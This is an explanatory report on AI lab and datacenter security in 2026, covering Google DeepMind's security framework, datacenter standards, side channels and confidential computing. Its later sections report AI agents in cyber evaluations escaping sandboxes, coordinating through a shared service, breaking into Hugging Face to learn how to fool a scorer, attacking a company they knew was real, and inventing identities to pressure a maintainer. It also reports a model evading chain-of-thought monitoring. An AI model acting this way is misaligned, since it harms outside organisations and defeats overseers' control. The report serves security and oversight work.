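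Prosecutors first charged him with four counts of trade secret theft, each carrying up to 10 years in prison, and later added charges of economic espionage. His lawyer told the jury that the documents were not legally trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's employee rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026 after deliberating for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

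On 1 September, Ding received a prison sentence one day short of a year. Ding also received two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026). The penalty is light compared with the possible value of the information, so a lab should not count on prosecution to deter the next insider.

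### Capability thresholds and recommended security levels

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, two months after Ding's arrest, and added recommended security levels in February 2025. The current version, 3.1, is Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, which is built around "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could, without extra protection, create a heightened risk of severe harm. For each level, Google names the minimum security it thinks every leading lab should apply. The security level numbers correspond to RAND's, but Google adopts RAND's goals without its lists of measures.

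| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Give enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add severe harm | 2+ | Automated defence and social adaptation could limit the damage |
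| Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | 2+ | Harm comes more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Speed up AI progress substantially (the model has already done so) | 3 | A thief could advance to more powerful models, though weights alone are worth less without the systems around them |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far greater capabilities |

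Level 2+ is Google's own addition, which extends RAND's SL2 to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. The measures "may include" a dedicated insider risk team, background checks, mock attacks that imitate advanced hackers, and round-the-clock incident response. These are known practice. Another measure, checking training data for signs of tampering, needs more adaptation.

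Google's argument about weapons has a gap. An amateur who wants to build a weapon does not have to steal the model, because a criminal group could steal the weights and publish them. The recommended security level therefore has to stop the most capable thief who might steal and publish the weights, not just the person who would use the model.

A model reaches the threshold for level 3 only once people have used it to speed up AI progress substantially. By then its weights have existed for a while and may already have been worth stealing. Google sets "alert thresholds" to give earlier warning, but places them only slightly before the critical thresholds.

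### How binding the levels are

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update by a member of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes level 2+ as a standard to which Google "commits". The framework's wording is weaker. It lets Google continue developing or releasing a model at a critical threshold if the weights have the recommended security, or if Google "otherwise" judges the security adequate. One possible ground is that the security matches that of other models with similar abilities or risks, so if every competitor protects its weights poorly, Google could treat poor protection as enough. It could also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

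These are therefore recommendations accompanied by an internal decision. Google DeepMind was blunter in its original 2024 framework, where it wrote that it would put development or deployment on hold, or introduce additional protocols, if protections were not ready, according to the entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents.

Outside critics object that Google has no detailed plan for the higher levels. Version 3.1 describes each in a single footnote. Level 3 may add measures to harden infrastructure, stop data from leaving and prevent any one person from gaining access alone. Level 4 may add isolation of the weights, stronger datacenter security and fewer points that an attacker could reach. The footnotes lack the detail a security engineer would need to build either level or an outsider would need to check it. The GovAI reviewer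 also complains that Google does not specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Google comes closest to replying in its framework. It argues that it cannot always anticipate which protections will suit models more advanced than today's, so it may choose them when a model reaches the threshold. It also argues that strong security at one company does little for society if others leave equivalent models exposed.

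The first argument is reasonable for software, which engineers can change in weeks, but less convincing for isolated networks and fortified buildings, which take much longer. Google may be able to move faster than a lab that rents its machines, since it controls its datacenters and much of its hardware, but it has not published a timetable that would show whether it can. The second argument explains why Google might hesitate to take on the burden of level 4 alone, but not why it lacks a plan, since a company can prepare for strong isolation without switching it on.

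RAND designed SL4 to defend against states' ordinary operations, so even a complete plan for SL4 would not address the hardest problem, a state's top-priority operation. A model able to automate AI research would be an obvious target for one. Google has set no threshold that calls for SL5, the level RAND designed for such operations.

### What Google reports about its newest model

Google has said little about the security level it meets. In 2025, Google DeepMind said it had put in place the level 2 security it then recommended, but gave no supporting detail. In its current framework, it says that its security may commonly exceed the recommended levels and that its infrastructure undergoes penetration tests. The level 2 claim is easy to believe given Google's resources, but level 2 was the lowest standard it had recommended.

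Google's models have since come closer to the thresholds. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. On 30 September, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its successor as the company's leading model. Google cannot rule out that Argon, without safeguards, is approaching the critical levels for both cyberattacks and biological information. Under the framework, a model that reached either level would call for level 2+.

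Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI now automates some parts of it. By Google's own assessment, then, level 3 is not yet due. The 217-page report's chapter on safety and security mitigations has sections on training, safeguards during use, account monitoring, AI control and trusted access, but none devoted to protecting the weights from theft.

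"AI control" means limiting the damage that a model could do if it worked against its owner. Google is in the same position as younger labs on AI control, because none of its defenses against hackers were designed for it. Google could not rule out that Argon was approaching a lower threshold it calls "stealth and situational awareness," where a model might undermine human control. It assigns no RAND level to that threshold. It notes that security against theft also helps stop a model from copying itself out, but concedes that RAND's scale was not specifically designed for this case.

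Google's main method is to monitor Argon's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out as it works, and a response team handles the alarms. Google says it avoids training Argon directly against these monitors because a model trained that way might learn to hide its reasoning instead of behaving better. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* summarises test results showing that Argon can often defeat this monitoring when it has a reason to, but that doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This gives some protection for now, but the protection would weaken if later models could do hard tasks without writing out their reasoning, and preventing that is a research problem.

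### Using AI to find software flaws

Google's best-documented security research aims instead to find flaws in software before attackers do. In 2024 Project Zero and Google DeepMind combined their work in Big Sleep, an AI agent that reads code, identifies possible flaws and runs programs to check them. The usual automated method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until it breaks. Big Sleep's first publicised find was a flaw that fuzzing had missed. Google later added CodeMender, an agent that also writes fixes.

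| Date of announcement | Result Google reported |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Big Sleep found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release |
| July 2025 | Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw, which Google said only attackers knew about |
| August 2025 | Big Sleep had found 20 flaws in open-source software |
| October 2025 | CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months |
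| September 2026 | Argon found a critical flaw in healthcare software that earlier leading models had missed |

The July 2025 result is the clearest example of what an AI lab gains from being part of a cloud company. Google's threat intelligence staff had seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw, and Big Sleep used those signs to find it. A lab with a good model but no such staff would not have known where to look.

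Google's figures show that the method works but not how well, because they omit how many flaws the agents missed, how many false alarms people had to check, and what each find cost. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) notes that Google did not name the healthcare software or say whether anyone had fixed it. Whatever its advantage in threat intelligence, Google's model has no clear lead in repair. Argon scored 68% on CWE-bench v1, a test of fixing security flaws, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and xAI's Grok 4.7, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*.

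Most of the published finds help protect software around the world. Google benefits too, because it uses a lot of open-source code, and each zero-day fixed is one fewer for a thief to use against the machines that hold Gemini. Google is also giving a version of Argon without cyber restrictions to its own teams and to selected outside defenders. Other agents are rewriting old code in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. One project covers more than 800,000 lines for the core of Fuchsia, an operating system that Google uses in smart-home displays, and that code is still under review. None of these projects is aimed specifically at protecting model weights.

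Google recommends only level 2+ security for the weights of a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks, partly because it expects that if the model leaked, defenders could use AI to find and fix flaws too. Big Sleep and CodeMender make that more plausible than it was in 2024. But a fix protects only those who install it, and hospitals often cannot take their systems offline to do so, while a thief could start attacking with the stolen model the same day.

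## Datacenter operators and the lack of an AI datacenter standard

Google trains its models in its own datacenters, on chips it designed, so it can settle most security questions within one company. Many other labs rent computing capacity, and their models may run on a cloud company's machines in a building owned by someone else. In that case, no single security team controls every route to the model.

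### Who is responsible for what

When three companies share a datacenter in this way, the owner of the building usually looks after the doors, guards, power and cooling. The cloud company looks after the servers, the network and the software that divides machines among customers, and the lab looks after its own accounts, code and weights. The exact split depends on the contracts.

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft also known as SP 800-239, describes a three-way "trust dilemma" in AI datacenters. A model's users want to keep their data private. The model's owner wants to protect the weights from theft and sabotage. The operator has to protect its machines from malicious code that the users or the model's owner might run. If another company owns the building, it is a fourth party.

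A hypothetical example shows how a request for physical access might pass through the companies. An accelerator (a chip specialised for AI calculations) fails in a server that holds part of a lab's model.

1. An engineer at the cloud company sees the fault and requests a repair. The request names the server, the part, the technician and a two-hour period.
2. A second employee of the cloud company approves the request, because the company owns the server.
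3. The cloud company moves the lab's work to another machine and cuts off the faulty server's access to the keys that decrypt the weights.
4. The building owner's guards check the technician's identity against the approved request and open one room. They do not judge whether the repair is necessary.
5. An escort opens the rack and watches the repair. Any part that can store data stays in the building until staff have destroyed it.
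6. The cloud company checks the server's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls the hardware, before putting the server back to work.

Although every step is known practice, the lab owns the most valuable thing in the server and approves none of the steps. It could demand a say over repairs in its contract, but Guo and Tomlinson note that hardware in such large clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, so approving every repair would slow the lab's training. Agreeing on the rules in advance and inspecting the records afterwards is more practical. Anthropic does roughly this when it requires its cloud partners to have controls equivalent to its own.

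The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), notes that Guo and Tomlinson treat security as a shared responsibility but place most emphasis on operators. That emphasis makes sense for firmware and networks, which customers often cannot inspect, but less so for stolen passwords or careless copying of the weights, which the lab is better placed to prevent.

### What the operators do

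Microsoft links datacenters in different places with dedicated fibre-optic cables so that they can train one model together. Guo and Tomlinson warn that linking sites can expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where an attacker could intercept or alter the traffic. Dedicated cables reduce the exposure, but they run for long distances outside guarded buildings, so the operator also has to encrypt the traffic. Encrypting a link is known practice, but operators have to adapt it to avoid slowing a training run.

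In March 2026, drones hit two Amazon Web Services datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026). Guards and badge readers offer no protection against drone strikes. An operator can keep copies of its customers' data in other regions, but each extra copy of a model's weights must also be protected from theft.

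Smaller operators often buy their security from specialists. AI Infra Summit's *Beneath the Racks* (2025), an advertisement for a conference talk, describes a fast-growing AI cloud company that runs work for OpenAI, Microsoft and the chip company NVIDIA. The company bought a ready-made system for checking the firmware of thousands of servers and chips, which the advertisement presents as something its customers demand. This is weak evidence, because the speaker's company makes such products and the cloud company is unnamed. Still, it is plausible that a new company with large customers would buy a product before building a research team.

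Mark Houpt, the security chief of the datacenter company DataBank, said in the CyberWire podcast *Is AI security actually a physical problem?* (2026) that datacenters had gone from anonymous warehouses to national security targets almost overnight. He argued that the fundamentals of security still apply, even to threats that did not exist two years earlier.

He is probably right about most thieves, but states can still breach companies with experience and resources. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems among the security breaches at leading AI companies, and it cites research suggesting that AI datacenters may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

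### What existing certifications cover

An operator can use certificates and auditors' reports to show customers that it follows good practice. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, compares the most widely used standards with the needs of an AI training site that has one owner and one user. The standards include ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security; SOC 2, an auditor's report on a service company's controls; NIST's general catalogues; and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls for cloud computing.

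The Foundation found that many of these controls still apply directly to AI datacenters. Their operators, like those of any other datacenter, need to know who has entered the building, limit what each administrator can do, encrypt stored data and practise responding to break-ins. Most of an operator's security work is therefore known practice.

The standards were not written with AI training in mind, however. They do not define model weights or training runs as critical data, and there is no common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights or the sabotage of training. This matters for checkpoints, for example, which are copies of a model saved during training so that work can resume after a failure. An auditor who treats them as ordinary backups may approve how an operator stores them without realising that each one is a complete, portable copy of the model.

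Another weakness of traditional audits is that they examine a system at one moment. Guo and Tomlinson argue that AI datacenters change so often that operators need automatic, continuous records. SecurityWeek's *AI Data Centers Are Being Built Faster Than They Can Be Secured* summarises Lava Labs' list of the ten biggest risks to AI infrastructure. Lava Labs ranks "certification gaps and provider transparency failures" eighth in severity, below risks such as compromised firmware.

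*Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards*, from the industry standards body TIA, recommends combining existing security and quality standards, while accepting that no single standard covers every scenario. That may be enough for a company that hosts ordinary business software, but a lab has no common measure for comparing how well two datacenters would protect its weights. In the Foundation's view, labs and operators must either treat an AI cluster as a traditional datacenter or improvise their own controls.

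*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, also found that there was no security standard specifically for AI datacenters. It drew on interviews and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. Guo and Tomlinson reached the same conclusion in July 2026. RAND's SL3 controls appeared a month later, but they address the theft of weights rather than every risk to a datacenter.

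These three studies agree on many of the gaps. None tested a working datacenter's defences, so they are good evidence about what the standards leave out but much weaker evidence about how easily someone could break into a particular site.

### Watching traffic inside a cluster

Security teams traditionally inspect traffic at the edge of a network, where data enters and leaves. In a training cluster, most traffic never reaches the edge, because each chip calculates how the model should change and the chips constantly exchange and add up their results. The connections between them often let one machine read or write another's memory directly, with little involvement from either operating system. The Foundation found that such networks lack the inspection points that many standards assume exist.

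As an illustration, 100,000 accelerators that each send 400 gigabits per second would produce 40 million gigabits per second in total. An operator would need 40,000 inspection devices, each handling 1,000 gigabits per second, to inspect all of this traffic. It could instead inspect samples or record only which machines communicate and how much they send, but a careful intruder might stay within the normal pattern.

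According to SecurityWeek, these internal connections are often unencrypted and poorly monitored. An intruder who gets into one machine may therefore be able to explore others with little risk of discovery.

A datacenter's exits are much easier to watch than the traffic inside it. Guo and Tomlinson suggest that high-security datacenters limit the rate at which data passes through their gateways, as Anthropic does. An operator that controls every exit can stop a large theft without understanding all the internal traffic.

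IAPS warns that a thief might also send weights out through the servers' management network, where the limits on the main network might not apply. A server normally contains a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely. It has its own network connection, works independently of the main operating system and can change the server's firmware. Someone who controlled many of these devices could also sabotage a whole cluster, and reinstalling the operating systems would not necessarily remove the intruder.

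The Foundation recommends treating the management network as one of the most sensitive parts of a datacenter, isolating it and checking who supplies its firmware, all of which is known practice. Finding flaws in the controllers takes more specialised work, and suppliers do some of it. For example, NVIDIA's researchers examine controller firmware, including components from other companies.

### The cost of stopping

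Security staff at an ordinary company can disconnect an infected computer. In a training cluster, thousands of machines work on the same calculation, and losing one can stop the whole run. The Foundation found that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain an attack.

Suppose a cluster has 100,000 accelerators that each cost $2 an hour. Stopping it for a day would waste $4.8 million. If a theft would cost the lab $480 million, and a one-day halt would certainly prevent it, halting would be worthwhile whenever the chance of a real theft was above 1%. But nobody on call at night is likely to know whether the chance is 0.5% or 5%. The cloud company may see the alarm first, while the lab bears most of the cost of a halt. The two companies therefore need to settle in their contract who can stop the cluster and who pays if the alarm was false.

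An attack can also look like a hardware fault. Some chips occasionally give a wrong answer without any error message, a problem called silent data corruption. Many defective chips pass the manufacturers' tests, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and the chips' errors can distort training. Security staff who notice strange results may not know whether a defective chip or a saboteur caused them.

Methods for handling faults can also help against sabotage. If one machine fails, the others can sometimes recalculate only the missing part of the current step instead of returning to the last checkpoint. An operator that can replace a broken machine without stopping the run can also remove a suspicious one. This will not work if an attacker controls the management network, because any machine may then be suspect. Removing a machine also doesn't show which checkpoints are safe, since a saboteur may have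 had access for weeks before anyone noticed.

The Foundation recommends that operators write separate response plans for stolen weights, altered checkpoints and manipulated training data. Writing and rehearsing such plans is known practice, but distinguishing subtle sabotage from ordinary errors in a huge training run is closer to a research problem.

### Sharing machines between customers

Cloud companies save money by letting several customers share hardware, sometimes even a single accelerator. Guo and Tomlinson describe several ways one customer could harm another. If the operator does not properly clear an accelerator's memory, the next customer may be able to read the previous customer's data. A malicious customer might also break out of the software meant to confine it and reach the underlying machine.

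Renting out a whole server avoids some of these problems but gives the customer complete control of the machine. The customer might be able to alter its firmware, and the change could remain when the next customer arrives. Wiping the disks would not remove the change, so the operator has to check or replace the firmware between customers.

Rowhammer attacks are harder to prevent. An attacker reads certain parts of a memory chip so rapidly that electrical disturbance changes bits stored nearby. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which this kind of attack on GPU memory damaged AI models without copying them, making the models much less accurate.

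These dangers are greatest for models that answer customers on shared machines. A lab training its most advanced model will usually want a cluster to itself, and the Foundation limited its study to such sites. However, SecurityWeek reports that some new datacenters buy less suitable processors with weaker isolation because better ones are hard to get.

### Buildings, leaking signals and suppliers

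Power and cooling have their own control systems, which datacenter companies often manage separately from the computers. An attacker who switches off the cooling can stop a cluster without breaking into its servers. AI clusters are especially sensitive to heat because they pack a lot of hardware into a small space. WilmerHale compares such an attack with an October 2026 incident in which attackers got into the refrigeration controls of hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until shops had to throw food away.

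Keeping building controls off the internet and limiting which suppliers can log in are known practices. The problem is often organisational, because the people who run the cooling and those who run the servers may work for different companies.

Computers also leak information through their power use and electromagnetic emissions, known as side channels. IAPS thinks that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against attackers who measure them, and that secret chip designs make it hard for independent researchers to check. In MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, an AI safety research institute uses a standard formula to work out how much a channel could carry:

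C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the maximum rate in bits per second, B is the signal's bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. If B is 1,000 hertz and the signal is as strong as the noise, the channel can carry at most 1,000 bits per second. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key could leak in about a quarter of a second.

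Keys are therefore a far more realistic target than weights. A thief who already has the encrypted files needs only the key. Noise 100 times stronger would reduce the rate to about 14 bits per second, but the key could still leak in around 18 seconds. These are theoretical limits and a real attack would probably be much slower, but they show how thoroughly a defender has to suppress a signal.

Governments have long shielded rooms that hold classified information. The Foundation says datacenter standards rarely recommend enough shielding outside classified sites. Shielding a datacenter mostly means adapting existing methods, but IAPS lists hardening the AI chips themselves among the projects that need government research funding.

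Securing the supply chain may be the slowest problem to solve, because a spy could tamper with cables and cooling units as well as chips. IAPS considers components from China especially risky and wants governments to find out where AI datacenters depend on them. Operators have limited power to insist on better checks, since only a few companies make the most important AI hardware and demand for it is intense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that some security improvements could come fairly quickly, but securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years.

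### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing could resolve part of the conflict between labs and operators, because a lab would no longer have to trust everyone who runs its machines. A typical system works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret cryptographic key into the chip, which the chip uses to prove its identity.
2. When the machine starts, a protected component called a hardware root of trust checks the firmware and software before they run.
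3. The chip produces a signed report of what it has loaded. This step is called attestation.
4. A computer that the lab controls compares the report with a list of approved software. If everything matches, it sends the chip the key to the weights, in a form that only this chip can read.
5. The chip decrypts the weights inside a protected area, the trusted execution environment. The operating system and the operator's staff cannot look inside.
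6. The program encrypts its answer before sending it back to the user.

This protects the weights from a curious administrator, a thief who steals a disk and another customer on the same machine.

Confidential computing does not protect against mistakes or malice in the approved program. If an employee of the lab gets a harmful version onto the approved list, the chip will run it and give it access to the weights. Distillation would still be possible. The operator can still switch the machine off, and a physical attacker may still learn something from its emissions. The lab also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Nor does confidential computing stop a model from misbehaving in ways its program allows.

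Training a model across many chips is harder to secure than using one to answer questions on a few. The weights and updates to them constantly move between chips, so protection inside each chip is of little use if anyone can read the data on the cables. Every connection needs encryption fast enough to keep up with the traffic. If every pair of chips in a 10,000-chip cluster needed its own key, the cluster would need about 50 million keys. Groups of chips could share keys, but then one leaked key would expose a whole group.

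Chip failures add to the difficulty because a replacement chip must be authenticated and given the right keys before it can join the run. Checkpoints must also stay encrypted while remaining available for recovery. A corrupted chip can spread bad results across the cluster, because the cluster adds up all the chips' results and returns the total to each chip. Attestation shows which software a chip has loaded, but not whether its calculations are all correct.

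It is still unclear how much protecting a full training run this way would slow a lab down. Each part has some precedent, so it is reasonable to describe the work as adapting existing methods, but making the parts work together on tens of thousands of chips may require research.

Datacenters that only run finished models to answer users are easier to secure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes such sites and concludes that companies could build them today with proven technologies. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for uses such as national security and emergency response, not as a replacement for ordinary commercial datacenters.

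*AI Security Priorities* proposes specialised hardware that would perform only a fixed set of operations and have no operating system, so an attacker would have fewer flaws to look for. Because its operations are fixed, the hardware would suit a finished model much better than experiments in which researchers keep changing the code.

### The standards work of 2026

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI datacenters. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory has begun work on this, as has its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which works with AI companies on testing and standards.

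In May 2026, Victoria Pillitteri, a manager at NIST, said she expected a draft cybersecurity profile for AI that summer, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). NIST's overlays for AI systems would accompany it. They are relevant to datacenters but are not a datacenter standard.

NIST and the US military's supercomputing programme then held an online workshop on 22 and 23 July to hear what operators and researchers needed, according to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026). The agenda (NIST, 2026) lists speakers from Amazon Web Services, the chip company Qualcomm, the server maker HPE and RAND. The SL5 Task Force presented its proposed standard for resisting attacks by states, and Bennett Tomlinson of CAISI gave a talk called "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework".

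CAISI does not appear to have published the text of that framework, so it is unclear which attackers it covers or whether an auditor could use it. By October, the centre had changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

SP 800-239 came out on 27 July, four days after the workshop. Guo and Tomlinson started from NIST's work on supercomputers, which resemble AI clusters but usually serve scientists instead of millions of customers. They divide a datacenter into four zones (computing, storage, outside access and management) and describe the threats to each. The access zone handles much more in an AI datacenter than in a supercomputer, because it receives questions from the public and exchanges data with other systems.

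The draft recommends that operators monitor more, apply zero trust, use secure hardware, require human approval for critical actions and plan for failures. Most of this is known practice, and little of it is specific enough for an auditor to check. The draft surveys the problem and should help somebody write a standard later. It leaves out buildings, power and cooling, personnel and the details of supply chain security, which a related NIST project will cover.

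Comments on the draft closed on 25 September, and no final version appears to have been published yet. It would be voluntary for private companies even once final. Wiley Rein expects that it may still be included in government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been, and advises companies to press for enough flexibility.

The Foundation suggests a quicker route, in which NIST would write an overlay for AI clusters based on its existing controls for systems where a breach would have a high impact. This would be stricter than NIST's outline for predictive AI systems, which assumes only the "moderate" set of controls. It would also let operators reuse much of the work they have done for other certifications.

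### Do operators do research or wait?

Large operators are taking part in the technical work. Amazon designs its own AI chips, so it can change the hardware as well as the rules for using it. At NIST's workshop, an Amazon employee compared security in AI datacenters with security in supercomputing centres and helped lead a session on best practices. HPE and Qualcomm gave talks on confidential computing. Companies that design hardware have the most opportunity to do this kind of research, but they also have a commercial interest in it.

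A company that owns buildings or rents out other firms' chips has less reason to do so. It cannot redesign an accelerator, and customers may not pay extra for protection they have no standard way to measure. IAPS argues that private companies are likely to underinvest anyway, because they would not bear the harm a breach would do to national security and other companies. It wants governments to fund research on chips, suppliers and the theft of weights, including through DARPA, the US military's research agency.

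Relying on governments alone has drawbacks too. In a study of ways to regulate AI security, RAND warns that overly strict requirements could hold back innovation and keep small firms out of the market. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for a new mechanism to coordinate federal agencies, since AI datacenters depend on several industries.

Customers can move faster than either. A large lab can refuse to rent a cluster unless the operator isolates its management network, checks firmware between customers and supports confidential computing. But labs have less bargaining power when chips are scarce, and each may ask for something different. A common standard would let an operator build to one set of requirements for all of them.

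The timing of a standard matters because operators are building AI datacenters at an unprecedented rate. IAPS notes that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to add later. An operator can update its software once a standard exists, but shielding a finished building or replacing its cooling controls would be far more expensive.

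## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems

Security teams at datacenters mostly try to keep attackers out. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had got out onto the internet and broken into other organisations' systems.

Most of these break-ins happened during cybersecurity evaluations, in which a lab measures how well a model can attack computers. The lab turns off many of the safeguards that customers' versions have so that it can measure the model's full ability. That leaves the sandbox as the main protection for outside systems.

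### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found a way to leave messages in a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

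Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer, and METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents ran their own code in 41 places in Hugging Face's live data service and downloaded four private code repositories.

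Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, and OpenAI could redact their report. Most of what is known about the warnings before the attack therefore comes from OpenAI, which discusses them fairly frankly in its technical report.

| Date | Warning | Response |
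|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | None that OpenAI describes |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced the activity to an evaluation and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | The shared service had crashed, and staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it | Staff rebuilt the service and blocked the known routes; cyber evaluations restarted on 7 July |
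| 19 July | An alarm went off about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the evaluation and linked the agents to the Hugging Face attack the next day |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July, one day after the evaluations restarted. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI later found less serious cases outside cyber testing. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that agents searching US government websites that summer exceeded their instructions. They found keys meant for software developers on the Department of Education's site, and they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. They do not seem to have obtained anything secret. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100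 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

### Anthropic's search through its records

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began checking the records of its own cyber evaluations. It examined 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of those runs led to break-ins at three organisations. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins.

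In four of the runs, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real one and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It carried on even though its written reasoning shows that it recognised the company as real. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

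The search had missed some runs. In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate incident. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. According to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), the model invented fake identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malware.

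It is much less clear what Meta's models did. *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) names Meta and OpenAI alongside Anthropic in an account of faulty test networks, but the article is from a partisan outlet and is weak evidence.

### Who ran the test environments

The contractor Irregular built the environments used in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew about the connection until July.

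Anthropic had kept these evaluations away from its sensitive systems and customer data, which protected Anthropic from the model but didn't protect anyone else. Anthropic now says that test networks need the same security as any other system its models run in, even when the companies in them are invented.

OpenAI ran ExploitGym on its own research infrastructure. Its designers blocked direct internet access to stop agents from contacting forbidden addresses, and gave them an internal service for downloading software. They did not plan well enough for agents that would attack that service or use it to cooperate.

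OpenAI does not name the team responsible for the environment. Its teams did not share information well. One group had seen the message board in May, but in early July the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand that it existed or why it mattered. OpenAI now plans to specify which teams must respond to a misbehaving model and who can pause the work.

### Pauses and staff moves

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it. In August it paused some other training and held back work on Astra.

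OpenAI paused training again in September. Condon links the announcement to the government websites because it came hours after OpenAI disclosed those cases on 25 September. The Straits Times instead attributes the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* supports the Straits Times account. Training resumed on 1 October, so an 11-day pause would have begun around 20 September, several days before the public heard about the government websites.

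Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. For several weeks, it also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments for its unreleased models. Nolan (2026) noted that this made Anthropic the second of the leading labs to reveal a pause in training over rogue agents. Anthropic said that evaluations and most of the training were running again by 31 August, though some environments still needed a manual review.

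Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, though not in response to the incidents. It began doing this in early April because it thought its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Product teams stopped developing most new features, and each had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job. Most had done so by early summer.

The drive produced useful controls. For example, Anthropic's computing clusters now block outbound traffic by default, and fewer accounts have permanent access to systems that hold model weights. The drive strengthened the systems where Anthropic expected an attack, but Anthropic admits that the work missed evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments. A contractor's test network had an open connection to the internet.

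### The case that basic security failed

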